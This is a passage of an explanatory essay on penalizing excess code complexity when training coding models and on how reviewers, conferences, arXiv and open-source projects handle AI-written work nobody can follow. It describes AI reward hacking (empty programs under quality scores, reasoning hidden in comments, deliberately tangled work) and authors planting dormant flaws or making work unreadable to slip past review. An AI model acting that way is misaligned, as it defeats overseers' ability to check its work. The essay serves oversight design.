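A flat penalty of 0.1 points per 1,000 lines deducts 0.03 points for the easy program and 0.30 for the hard one. The model loses ten times as many points on the hard program, even though it has hardly any code to remove.

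A charge that grows more slowly with size reduces this problem. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a charge in the training of the company's own coding model:

*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)¹⁻*ᑫ* − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)],

where *k* and *q* set how sharply the curve bends. Here *x* does not measure the complexity of the code. It is a weighted combination of the tokens the agent uses for thinking, calling tools, reading their output and writing its final message, plus the numbers of tool calls and turns. The aim is to make the agent quick on easy requests while letting it think longer about hard ones. Cursor reports that the agent learned efficient habits, such as calling several tools at once. An agent could still write a convoluted program quickly, or spend a long time finding a simple one.

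The same curve can penalize code length if *x* is the number of lines in hundreds. The table uses *k* = 1 and *q* = ½, and multiplies the result by 0.015 so that the penalty for the easy program is again 0.03. In the last row, the penalty is half the excess share. The "avoidable" columns show how much smaller the penalty would be if the model submitted the shorter version.

| Charge | Easy task, total | Easy task, avoidable | Hard task, total | Hard task, avoidable |
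|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.300 | 0.015 |
| Curved | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.137 | 0.004 |
| Half the excess share | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Under the flat penalty, 0.285 of the 0.300 points deducted on the hard task are for lines the task needs. The curve halves the total but leaves the model almost no reason to trim the long program. The penalty on excess lines deducts nothing for necessary ones and still gives the model a reason to trim both programs.

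The unavoidable part of a penalty is sometimes harmless. Many training methods, including Cursor's, compare several attempts at the same task, so a penalty that every attempt receives doesn't change which one scores highest. It matters when the model can give up. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of solving the hard task, writes 3,000 lines whether or not it succeeds, and scores zero if it gives up. Under the flat penalty, trying scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 points on average, so giving up is better. Under the penalty on excess, trying scores 0.175 on average, so it is better than giving up.

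Applying the charge only to programs that pass their tests would help, because trying the hard task would then earn 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 points even under the flat charge. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend rewarding secondary goals in code generation only when the code already works, so that a pleasant style can't make up for a failure. But a flat charge still wipes out the reward for a correct program of 10,000 lines. For the million lines of the Bun rewrite, the flat charge would deduct about 101 points and the curved one about 3. A charge of half the excess share can never deduct more than half a point.

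Rewarding work that convinces a weaker checker, as in the prover-verifier game, targets legibility directly, but OpenAI's experiment showed that it does not necessarily make work shorter. A small checker might follow all 300 lines of the easy program, so the model would lose no points for the 240 extra lines. The checker might also fail to follow even the shortest version of the hard program, and the model would then lose points for difficulty it couldn't avoid.

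A reward can include an allowance for difficulty, but the allowance has to be based on the task or on other people's solutions to it. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to write tests, and multiply the reward for successful tests by up to two when the program being tested is harder. They estimate the program's difficulty from its Halstead difficulty and a maintainability score. This is reasonable because the model is testing somebody else's program. If a model earned more reward for writing code with a high complexity score, it could increase its reward by adding complexity.

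### How could an author game these charges?

Penalizing length can make code denser. A penalty per line encourages long lines, and a penalty per token encourages one-letter names and clever shortcuts. Kadam cites a finding that models already tend to write code that is "shorter yet more complicated" than reference solutions. Any penalty that covers only some kinds of text would also encourage models to write more of the other kinds. During Composer 2's training, Cursor noticed that the model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, though Cursor doesn't attribute this to the length penalty in its report. Cursor sometimes adds new rewards to correct such behavior.

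A program's complexity score can improve without the program becoming easier to understand. A function with nine decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 10. If the author divides it into three functions with three decisions each, every function scores 4, although the program makes the same decisions as before. The split may help readers if each function has a clear purpose, but it may confuse them if the divisions are arbitrary. The maintainability score that Shi and colleagues use adds points for comments. By their formula, a program in which a fifth of the lines are comments gains about 18 points out of 100, even if the comments are useless.

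A program can be short because its complexity is in its dependencies. The two-line program that calls Python's maximum function, for example, uses a loop inside Python itself. That is good practice, since many people have used and checked that function. But an author could also put 2,000 new lines in a separate package and call it with one line. The reviewer would see a tiny change that relies on 2,000 lines of unfamiliar code. To prevent this, the overseer can count new code wherever the author puts it, including packages the project didn't use before, and not penalize calls to code the project already relies on.

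Penalizing excess complexity requires looking for a simpler version of the work, and at scale another AI model will usually do this. That simplifier may drop edge cases. For example, a 300-line program might contain 60 lines for ordinary inputs and 240 for rare ones. If no test covers the rare inputs, the simplifier can delete those 240 lines and report an excess of 80%. The true excess may then be smaller than the measured excess, and training on that measurement would teach the model that wrote the program to leave out useful safeguards. Kadam cites an experiment on repeated AI revision in which adding an automated code check raised the rate of hidden degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the check's rules missed the removal of defensive code.

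The author should therefore be able to challenge the simpler version. One input on which the two programs behave differently shows that they are not equivalent, and anyone can confirm this by running both. Someone then has to decide whether the difference matters under the specification, as with the guard against empty lists in the ten-line maximum function.

**The simplifier may favor the author.** A simplifier that is a copy of the author may treat the author's habits as normal and leave them in place. Kadam notes that AI judges tend to prefer their own output. A copy could also leave complexity in on purpose. It would be better to use a model from another developer and reward it for each line it removes without a successful challenge. The reward gives the simplifier a reason to search hard, but also a reason to delete code that the tests don't cover.

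A penalty on the excess share rewards authors for combining changes. The penalties for the easy and hard programs total 0.425 points if they are submitted separately. Combined, the programs have 3,300 lines, of which 390 are removable, and the penalty is only 0.059. Basing the penalty on the number of removable lines removes this incentive. At 0.1 points per 100 removable lines, the total is 0.39 whether or not the author combines the programs. The hard program's penalty would then be 0.15, six times as much as before, but all of it would still be for lines the program didn't need.

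The most serious weakness of penalizing excess complexity is that some code resists simplification. If a program is so tangled that the simplifier can't tell which parts matter, the simplifier finds nothing to remove, and the program looks the same as one that needs all its complexity. A model under strong pressure from this penalty could learn to write work that only it can simplify, which would be worse for an overseer than plain padding. Rewarding the model for convincing a weaker checker would discourage this, because tangled work is hard to follow. The penalty and the reward might therefore work better together than either does alone, but the combination would need testing, and the checker would still mark down some work that is hard for good reasons.

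### What happens when models train on quality scores?

The crudest way to game a quality score is to write almost nothing. Kadam cites a project called REAL in which a model rewarded only for code quality learned to produce empty programs or comments, since an empty program has no bad structure or security holes. The methods in the review that avoided this outcome also rewarded the model for correct code. Another defense is to require a minimum size. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) presents a code-quality test that accepts a program for comparison only if its functions reach a tenth of the human version's average length or Halstead volume. This excludes empty programs without requiring the model to match human complexity.

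Rewarding code quality can also make code more correct. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a code-writing model, DiffuCoder, on the score from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors and poor style without running it. The model scored 67.1 on a standard set of programming problems, compared with 53.9 after training on test results. It had been failing so many tests that their results gave it little to learn from, while Pylint could still detect problems such as undefined names. The benefit was smaller or absent on other problems and with a second model. The scores measure correctness, so they don't show whether the code became simpler.

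Length makes many other results hard to interpret. Training on human or AI ratings tends to lengthen answers, and training on automated code checks tends to shorten them. Line counts, comments and complexity scores all change with length. A program may get a better readability rating because it is clearer or only longer. Kadam found no study of code that controlled for length in training rewards based on AI ratings.

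Studies also rarely measure side effects. Of the 628 studies in the review, only 70 (11%) measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted. Nearly three in ten of the reported improvements had no accompanying result for correctness. A study can report halving the complexity of a model's code without checking whether the code became slower, less secure or more likely to fail.

Kadam also tested a simple alternative, which was to ask a model for several programs and keep the one that scored best on automated code checks. In at least 13 of 16 comparisons with the same number of model calls, this matched or beat asking for quality, planning first, self-criticism, using an AI reviewer and looking up examples. The comparisons used measures that had played no part in choosing the program. Of 66 published techniques, only one clearly beat this baseline on the technique's main goal,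 which is about as many as would do so by chance.

Generating several programs would also help an overseer estimate excess. If four attempts at the same task pass the same tests with 60, 90, 250 and 300 lines, the overseer has good reason to ask what the extra lines in the longest ones do. This method doesn't need a separate simplifier, and the author can't make the task look harder by padding a single attempt. But if all four programs come from the same model, they may share the same faults, and the shortest may have left out something necessary. For the two versions of Google's Gemma model that Kadam tested, correctness on hidden tests fell as the number of programs to choose from increased. Choosing the neatest of many programs makes it more likely that the chosen one looks good but has a flaw the visible tests missed.

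### Would a maintainer merge it?

The coding company Cognition measures quality by asking experienced maintainers what they would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some requirements are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other requirements, such as style and readability, it meets.

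One kind of requirement limits the scope of a change. For each task, the maintainer can set a maximum number of changed lines, changed files, or lines added to the program overall. This comes close to penalizing only the excess, since the maintainer knows roughly how much code the task needs. Hard tasks can have higher limits than easy ones, and the model can't raise a limit by writing more.

Some unnecessary complexity doesn't show up in a line count. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, it used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program behaved correctly and was no longer than it should have been. But if somebody later changed where warnings go, the later lines of these warnings would still go to the old place. The maintainer had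 made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

The developers also tried to break their own grading. Acting as a lazy or hostile programmer, they looked for a bad solution that would pass. They then wrote a valid solution unlike the expected one to see whether it would fail. In proof systems, these are tests of soundness and completeness. A penalty on complexity needs both tests. The overseer should try to get convoluted work past the penalty, and also submit long work that an expert considers necessary to see whether it loses points.

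The average reference solution in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) changes 89% more lines than in the previous version. The benchmark also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both. A flat penalty on length would lower the model's score for making the second fix. At the benchmark's release in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version.

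These scores combine correctness, thoroughness and design, so they don't show how often a solution lost points for being too complex. An AI judge also grades some of the requirements, so the scores could again favor longer solutions. In Kadam's tests on FrontierCode, however, a separate judge that controlled for length ranked solutions much as the official grading did, with a correlation of 0.86.

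Few projects can spend 40 hours writing the requirements for one change. A maintainer can still estimate how large a change should be before seeing it and ask the author to justify anything much larger. This works for familiar tasks, such as adding a function or fixing a known bug. But if an AI system solved a problem that no person has solved, such as the Riemann hypothesis, nobody would know how long the solution should be.

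## What should a reviewer do with work that nobody can follow?

The reviewer should usually first ask for a version people can follow. If the author can't supply one, it makes sense to accept the work only if a flaw would do little harm or if a check that doesn't depend on reading the work shows that it is sound. Better training may reduce unnecessary complexity, but some work will still be too complex to follow because the problem is hard.

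### When is it worth accepting work unread?

Let *B* be the benefit of sound work, *L* the loss from flawed work and *p* the probability that the work has a flaw. Accepting the work pays on average only if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*,

which means that *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* is 1 and *L* is 50, *p* must be below 1/51, or about 2%. If a flaw costs only as much as sound work gains, accepting pays at any *p* below 50%. An overseer can therefore reasonably accept an unread script that draws one chart and refuse an unread payment system, even if both are equally likely to have a flaw.

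It is hard to estimate *p* for work that nobody can follow. An author's past work gives some guidance about honest mistakes. If three of the author's last 100 similar programs had serious flaws, 3% is a reasonable starting point. But past work is weak evidence about deliberate flaws, because an author could write 100 good programs and put a flaw in the one that matters.

A check other than reading can lower *p*. Suppose 1,000 programs each have a 10% chance of a flaw, and *L* is 50. Accepting them all would gain 900 points from the 900 sound programs and lose 5,000 from the 100 flawed ones, a net loss of 4,100. If a check passes every sound program but only 18 of the flawed ones, those 18 lose 900 points, which cancels the gain. Accepting whatever passes is therefore worthwhile only if the check catches more than 82% of the flawed programs.

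### What are the alternatives?

| Choice | Main cost | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it unread | Lets flaws through | Work where a flaw does little harm and is easy to undo |
| Refuse it | Loses sound work | Work where a flaw would be very costly and no other check exists |
| Ask for a simpler version | Takes the author's time and may add new mistakes | Work with a lot of excess |
| Ask the author to split it | Can hide flaws that involve several parts | Large changes with parts that make sense alone |
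| Have someone else rebuild it | Means doing the work twice | Programs with a clear specification |
| Demand a formal proof | Requires a precise specification | Theorems and exact properties of programs |
| Accept it for limited use | Gives up part of the benefit | Programs that can run in isolation and plans with small trials |

Reviewers say they choose differently depending on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners what they would do if part of a change seemed fine but they couldn't verify it in time. For human-written changes, 44.7% would ask for specific evidence and 19.8% would approve the change with a note about the doubt. For AI-written changes, these figures fell to 28.7% and 5.5%, and blocking the change became the most common answer. Blocking is sensible when a flaw could do serious damage, but it is wasteful when the project could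 undo the change in a minute.

Splitting a change makes each part easier to understand. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a Pac-Man-style game, with three planted defects. Half saw the changes as one pull request and half as two. The main finding was that splitting the changes led to fewer false alarms, not that it helped reviewers catch more defects. Splitting may therefore help sound work get accepted without making flawed work much less likely to pass. The changes were also much smaller than those that overwhelm reviewers.

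Limiting how the work is used reduces the damage a flaw can do. An overseer could test a power grid plan in one small region, or run a program without network access. Suppose such a trial brings half the usual benefit but keeps the damage from a flaw to 2 points instead of 50. The trial is worthwhile at any *p* below 20%. But a successful trial doesn't justify removing the limits if a deliberate flaw could stay inactive until they are gone.

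### How does rebuilding work?

To rebuild a program, an independent programmer or AI system writes a new one from the specification without seeing the original code. The overseer then runs both programs on the same inputs. Where the results differ, at least one program is wrong or the specification is unclear. The overseer can investigate those inputs without reading either program in full.

Some reviewers already rewrite part of a change to check it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 20.5% of practitioners said they do this for complicated logic in AI-written changes, compared with 11.1% for human-written changes.

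AI makes it much cheaper to rebuild an entire program. The first Bun rewrite used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. A second one at the same price would cost less than paying people to read for 2,020 hours at any wage above about $82 an hour. Bun's old version would serve as most of the specification.

Agreement between the two programs is weaker evidence when the rebuild is less independent of the original. Two copies of the same model may misread the specification in the same way. In the example with a 10% chance of a flaw, the comparison has to expose more than 82% of flaws, which it can't do if the two programs share a fifth of them. It can also miss a flaw that appears only on an untested input, such as code that copies passwords on one particular day.

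The overseer can deal with that last problem by using the rebuilt program and discarding the original. This would remove any flaw the first author planted, unless the second author happened to add the same one. It works best if the rebuild is readable. If the rebuild is much shorter, much of the original was unnecessary.

Rebuilding works less well for plans. Two planners given the same goals may produce different plans that are both good, and the overseer can't run both and compare the results. Even if the plans agree, both planners may have relied on the same mistaken belief.

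### When does it pay to be unreadable?

The probability that unreadable work contains a flaw depends partly on how reviewers treat such work. Suppose they catch half of the flaws in readable work but accept 80% of unreadable work, whether or not it has a flaw. An author who knows about a flaw can then raise the chance of acceptance from 50% to 80% by making the work unreadable. The author gains nothing by doing this if reviewers accept half of unreadable work or less.

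The limit on accepting unreadable work gets stricter as reviewers get better at catching flaws in readable work. If they catch 90% of those flaws, a flawed readable submission has a 10% chance of acceptance, so they must keep the acceptance rate for flawed unreadable work below 10%. Penalizing authors when reviewers catch a flaw also makes the limit stricter. Suppose an author gains one point for acceptance and loses half a point for getting caught. With a 50% chance of each, a flawed readable submission earns 0.25 points on average. If unreadable work can be refused but not penalized, reviewers must keep its acceptance rate below 25% when it is flawed.

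This limit applies only to flawed work. If tests or a rebuild stop most flawed submissions, reviewers can accept unreadable work that passes without rewarding anyone for making it hard to follow. Proof-checking software stops nearly all false proofs, so an author gains almost nothing by making a formal proof unreadable.

There is some evidence of an incentive to make work hard to follow. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* found that participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. But many reviewers say they would block or postpone a large AI-written change they couldn't verify, so for such changes the incentive may already favor readable work. Where the incentive favors unreadable work, training that rewarded acceptance could make flawed work less readable even if the model didn't intend to mislead anyone.

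### How much honest work would a stricter rule refuse?

Suppose reviewers can't follow 102 submissions, of which 100 are sound and two are flawed. If they accept 40% of them instead of 80%, authors no longer gain from submitting unreadable work, but reviewers reject 40 more sound submissions.

Reviewers can recover most of this loss by asking for a rewrite. Suppose they ask every author for a readable version before deciding, and half the authors can supply one. Reviewers accept the 50 sound rewrites and 20 of the 50 sound submissions that are still unreadable. In the table, sound work adds 1 point and flawed work subtracts 50.

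| Policy | Sound work accepted | Flawed work accepted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 80% of unreadable work | 80 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Accept 40% of unreadable work | 40 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ask for a rewrite, then accept 40% of what is still unreadable | 70 | 0.9 | 25 |

The first two policies break even because two flaws in 102 submissions is exactly the 1/51 limit. All 25 points come from the rewrites, since reviewers catch half the flaws in work they can read. The table leaves out the effect on authors who want to hide a flaw. Each time the stricter rule leads such an author to submit readable work, the chance of accepting the flaw falls from 80% to 50%, which adds another 15 points.

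Reviewers have to ask for the rewrite before they accept any unreadable work. If they accepted 40% of it immediately and asked for rewrites of the rest, a flawed submission could get two chances. It would have a 40% chance of being accepted at first and, if refused, a 50% chance after the rewrite. That makes 70% in total, so being unreadable would again be an advantage.

The assumption that half of authors can supply a readable version is only an example, and the real share will depend on how much of the complexity is unnecessary. An author whose work is hard to follow because the problem is hard may have nothing to simplify, and would then need another way to show that the work is sound, such as a formal proof or a rebuild.

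### What are conferences and arXiv doing?

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced rules for 2027 to address both the number of papers and how well authors understand them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organizers worry about having too many papers to discuss properly, and about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

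Each author may appear on at most five submissions, to limit volume. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so that authors stand behind their work and don't submit unfinished drafts. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* contain the rule aimed most directly at understanding. A human author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes and explain the main ideas of the proof, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. The video may not correct an error or supply a missing proof. If the authors don't upload the video by the deadline, the paper counts as withdrawn.

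A good talk shows that an author understands the main argument, but the author may still have missed a flaw in one of its steps. The rule can also exclude sound work, because reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This seems hard to reconcile with the organizers' statement that they are evaluating the paper, not the video.

So far, the rules have not kept submissions down. STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organizers had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been even more without the limit of five. It is too early to judge the videos, since authors won't learn the conference's decisions until February 2027.

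Other conferences are also changing their rules. ICLR, a machine learning conference, limits authors to 20 papers, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. Both limits target volume, though the second also favors people with a track record. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are asking researchers how another major theory conference should change its review process and format.

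arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a cap of two new papers per submitter per month in October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In September, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

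The cap limits only volume, and people can get around it. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month. The cap also gives authors a reason to combine several short papers into a long one, which saves arXiv some paperwork but doesn't reduce what readers have to check.

In October, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is weak evidence against the cap, especially because STOC required authors to submit their papers to arXiv by its November 2 deadline. Many of STOC's 1,665 papers probably arrived in October, and the increase from September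 was only 1,789.

arXiv also has a rule about responsibility. Authors whose papers contain unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. This catches authors who didn't read their own papers carefully. An author who removes the false references can still submit a proof without understanding it.

### What do open-source projects require?

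Many open-source projects hold the contributor responsible for AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, in which 118 had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects expect the contributor to understand, test and maintain the code. *We Permit the Use of AI* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) argues that projects allowing AI should say how much human involvement and accountability they expect.

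These rules are mostly meant to ensure that contributors understand their code and take responsibility for it, though they may also reduce the number of contributions by making each one more work to submit. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) finds that projects want to protect maintainers' attention, keep someone accountable and preserve ways for newcomers to learn. A contributor who understands the code can explain a confusing part or write a simpler version. In the survey of 239 practitioners, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a main reason to pause review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for human-written changes.

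Early results are mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which projects that adopted AI policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion during review. The policies may not be the cause, since projects that write them may already care more about review. In another study they cite, researchers estimated that pressure from AI-written contributions lowered the share of one-time contributors' changes that projects merged by 18%. Some of the refused changes were probably poor, but projects may also be turning away honest newcomers.

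It is hard to check in writing whether contributors understand their work, because they can ask an AI system to answer the reviewer's questions. A live conversation or a video like STOC's is a better test, but few volunteer projects have time to do this for every change. They could save it for large changes and for parts of the program where a flaw would do the most damage.

### Would refusing unreadable work give up useful discoveries?

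People often benefit from things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. If AI systems make discoveries that no person can follow, an overseer who insists on understanding them could reject useful drugs, designs and theorems.

Avasthi (2026) makes a related objection to arXiv's cap, arguing that it ties the pace of science to how much time human moderators have instead of how much science people are doing. The cap, which also counts rejected papers, can delay a third paper that is sound, clear and easy to check, so the objection is strong against limits on volume. It is weaker against refusing unreadable work, because an author can still get that work accepted by showing in some other way that it is sound.

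Doctors didn't need to know how aspirin worked to rely on it, because they could observe whether patients felt better. A computer-checked proof similarly lets people rely on a theorem without following the argument. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be a poor fit for a conference that expects authors to explain their ideas, although STOC considers requests for exceptions. But mathematicians could still use the theorem if a conference rejected the paper.

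The decision rule also allows a reviewer to accept very valuable work despite a high chance of a flaw. If the benefit is 100 and the loss is 50, accepting is better than rejecting whenever the chance of a flaw is below about 67%. Even then, waiting for a check may be better. Suppose a discovery would bring one point a year for ten years, a flaw would lose 50 points, and the chance of a flaw is 10%. Accepting the discovery now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. Spending six months on a rebuild that catches 80% of flaws reduces the benefit of sound work to 9.5 points, but it also cuts the chance of accepting flawed work to 2%, so the average rises to 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.02 × 50 = 7.55 points. The delay is worthwhile unless the effort of rebuilding outweighs the gain of 3.55 points.

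The objection is hardest to answer for work that people can check only by following it. A new plan for a power grid might prevent blackouts for years and then fail in a rare kind of storm. A trial in one region probably wouldn't include such a storm, and a simulation might leave out whatever makes the plan fail. An overseer who refuses plans like this will lose some good ones. But if a flaw would do 50 times as much harm as a sound plan does good, refusing is still better unless the overseer has good reason to put the chance of a flaw below 2%.
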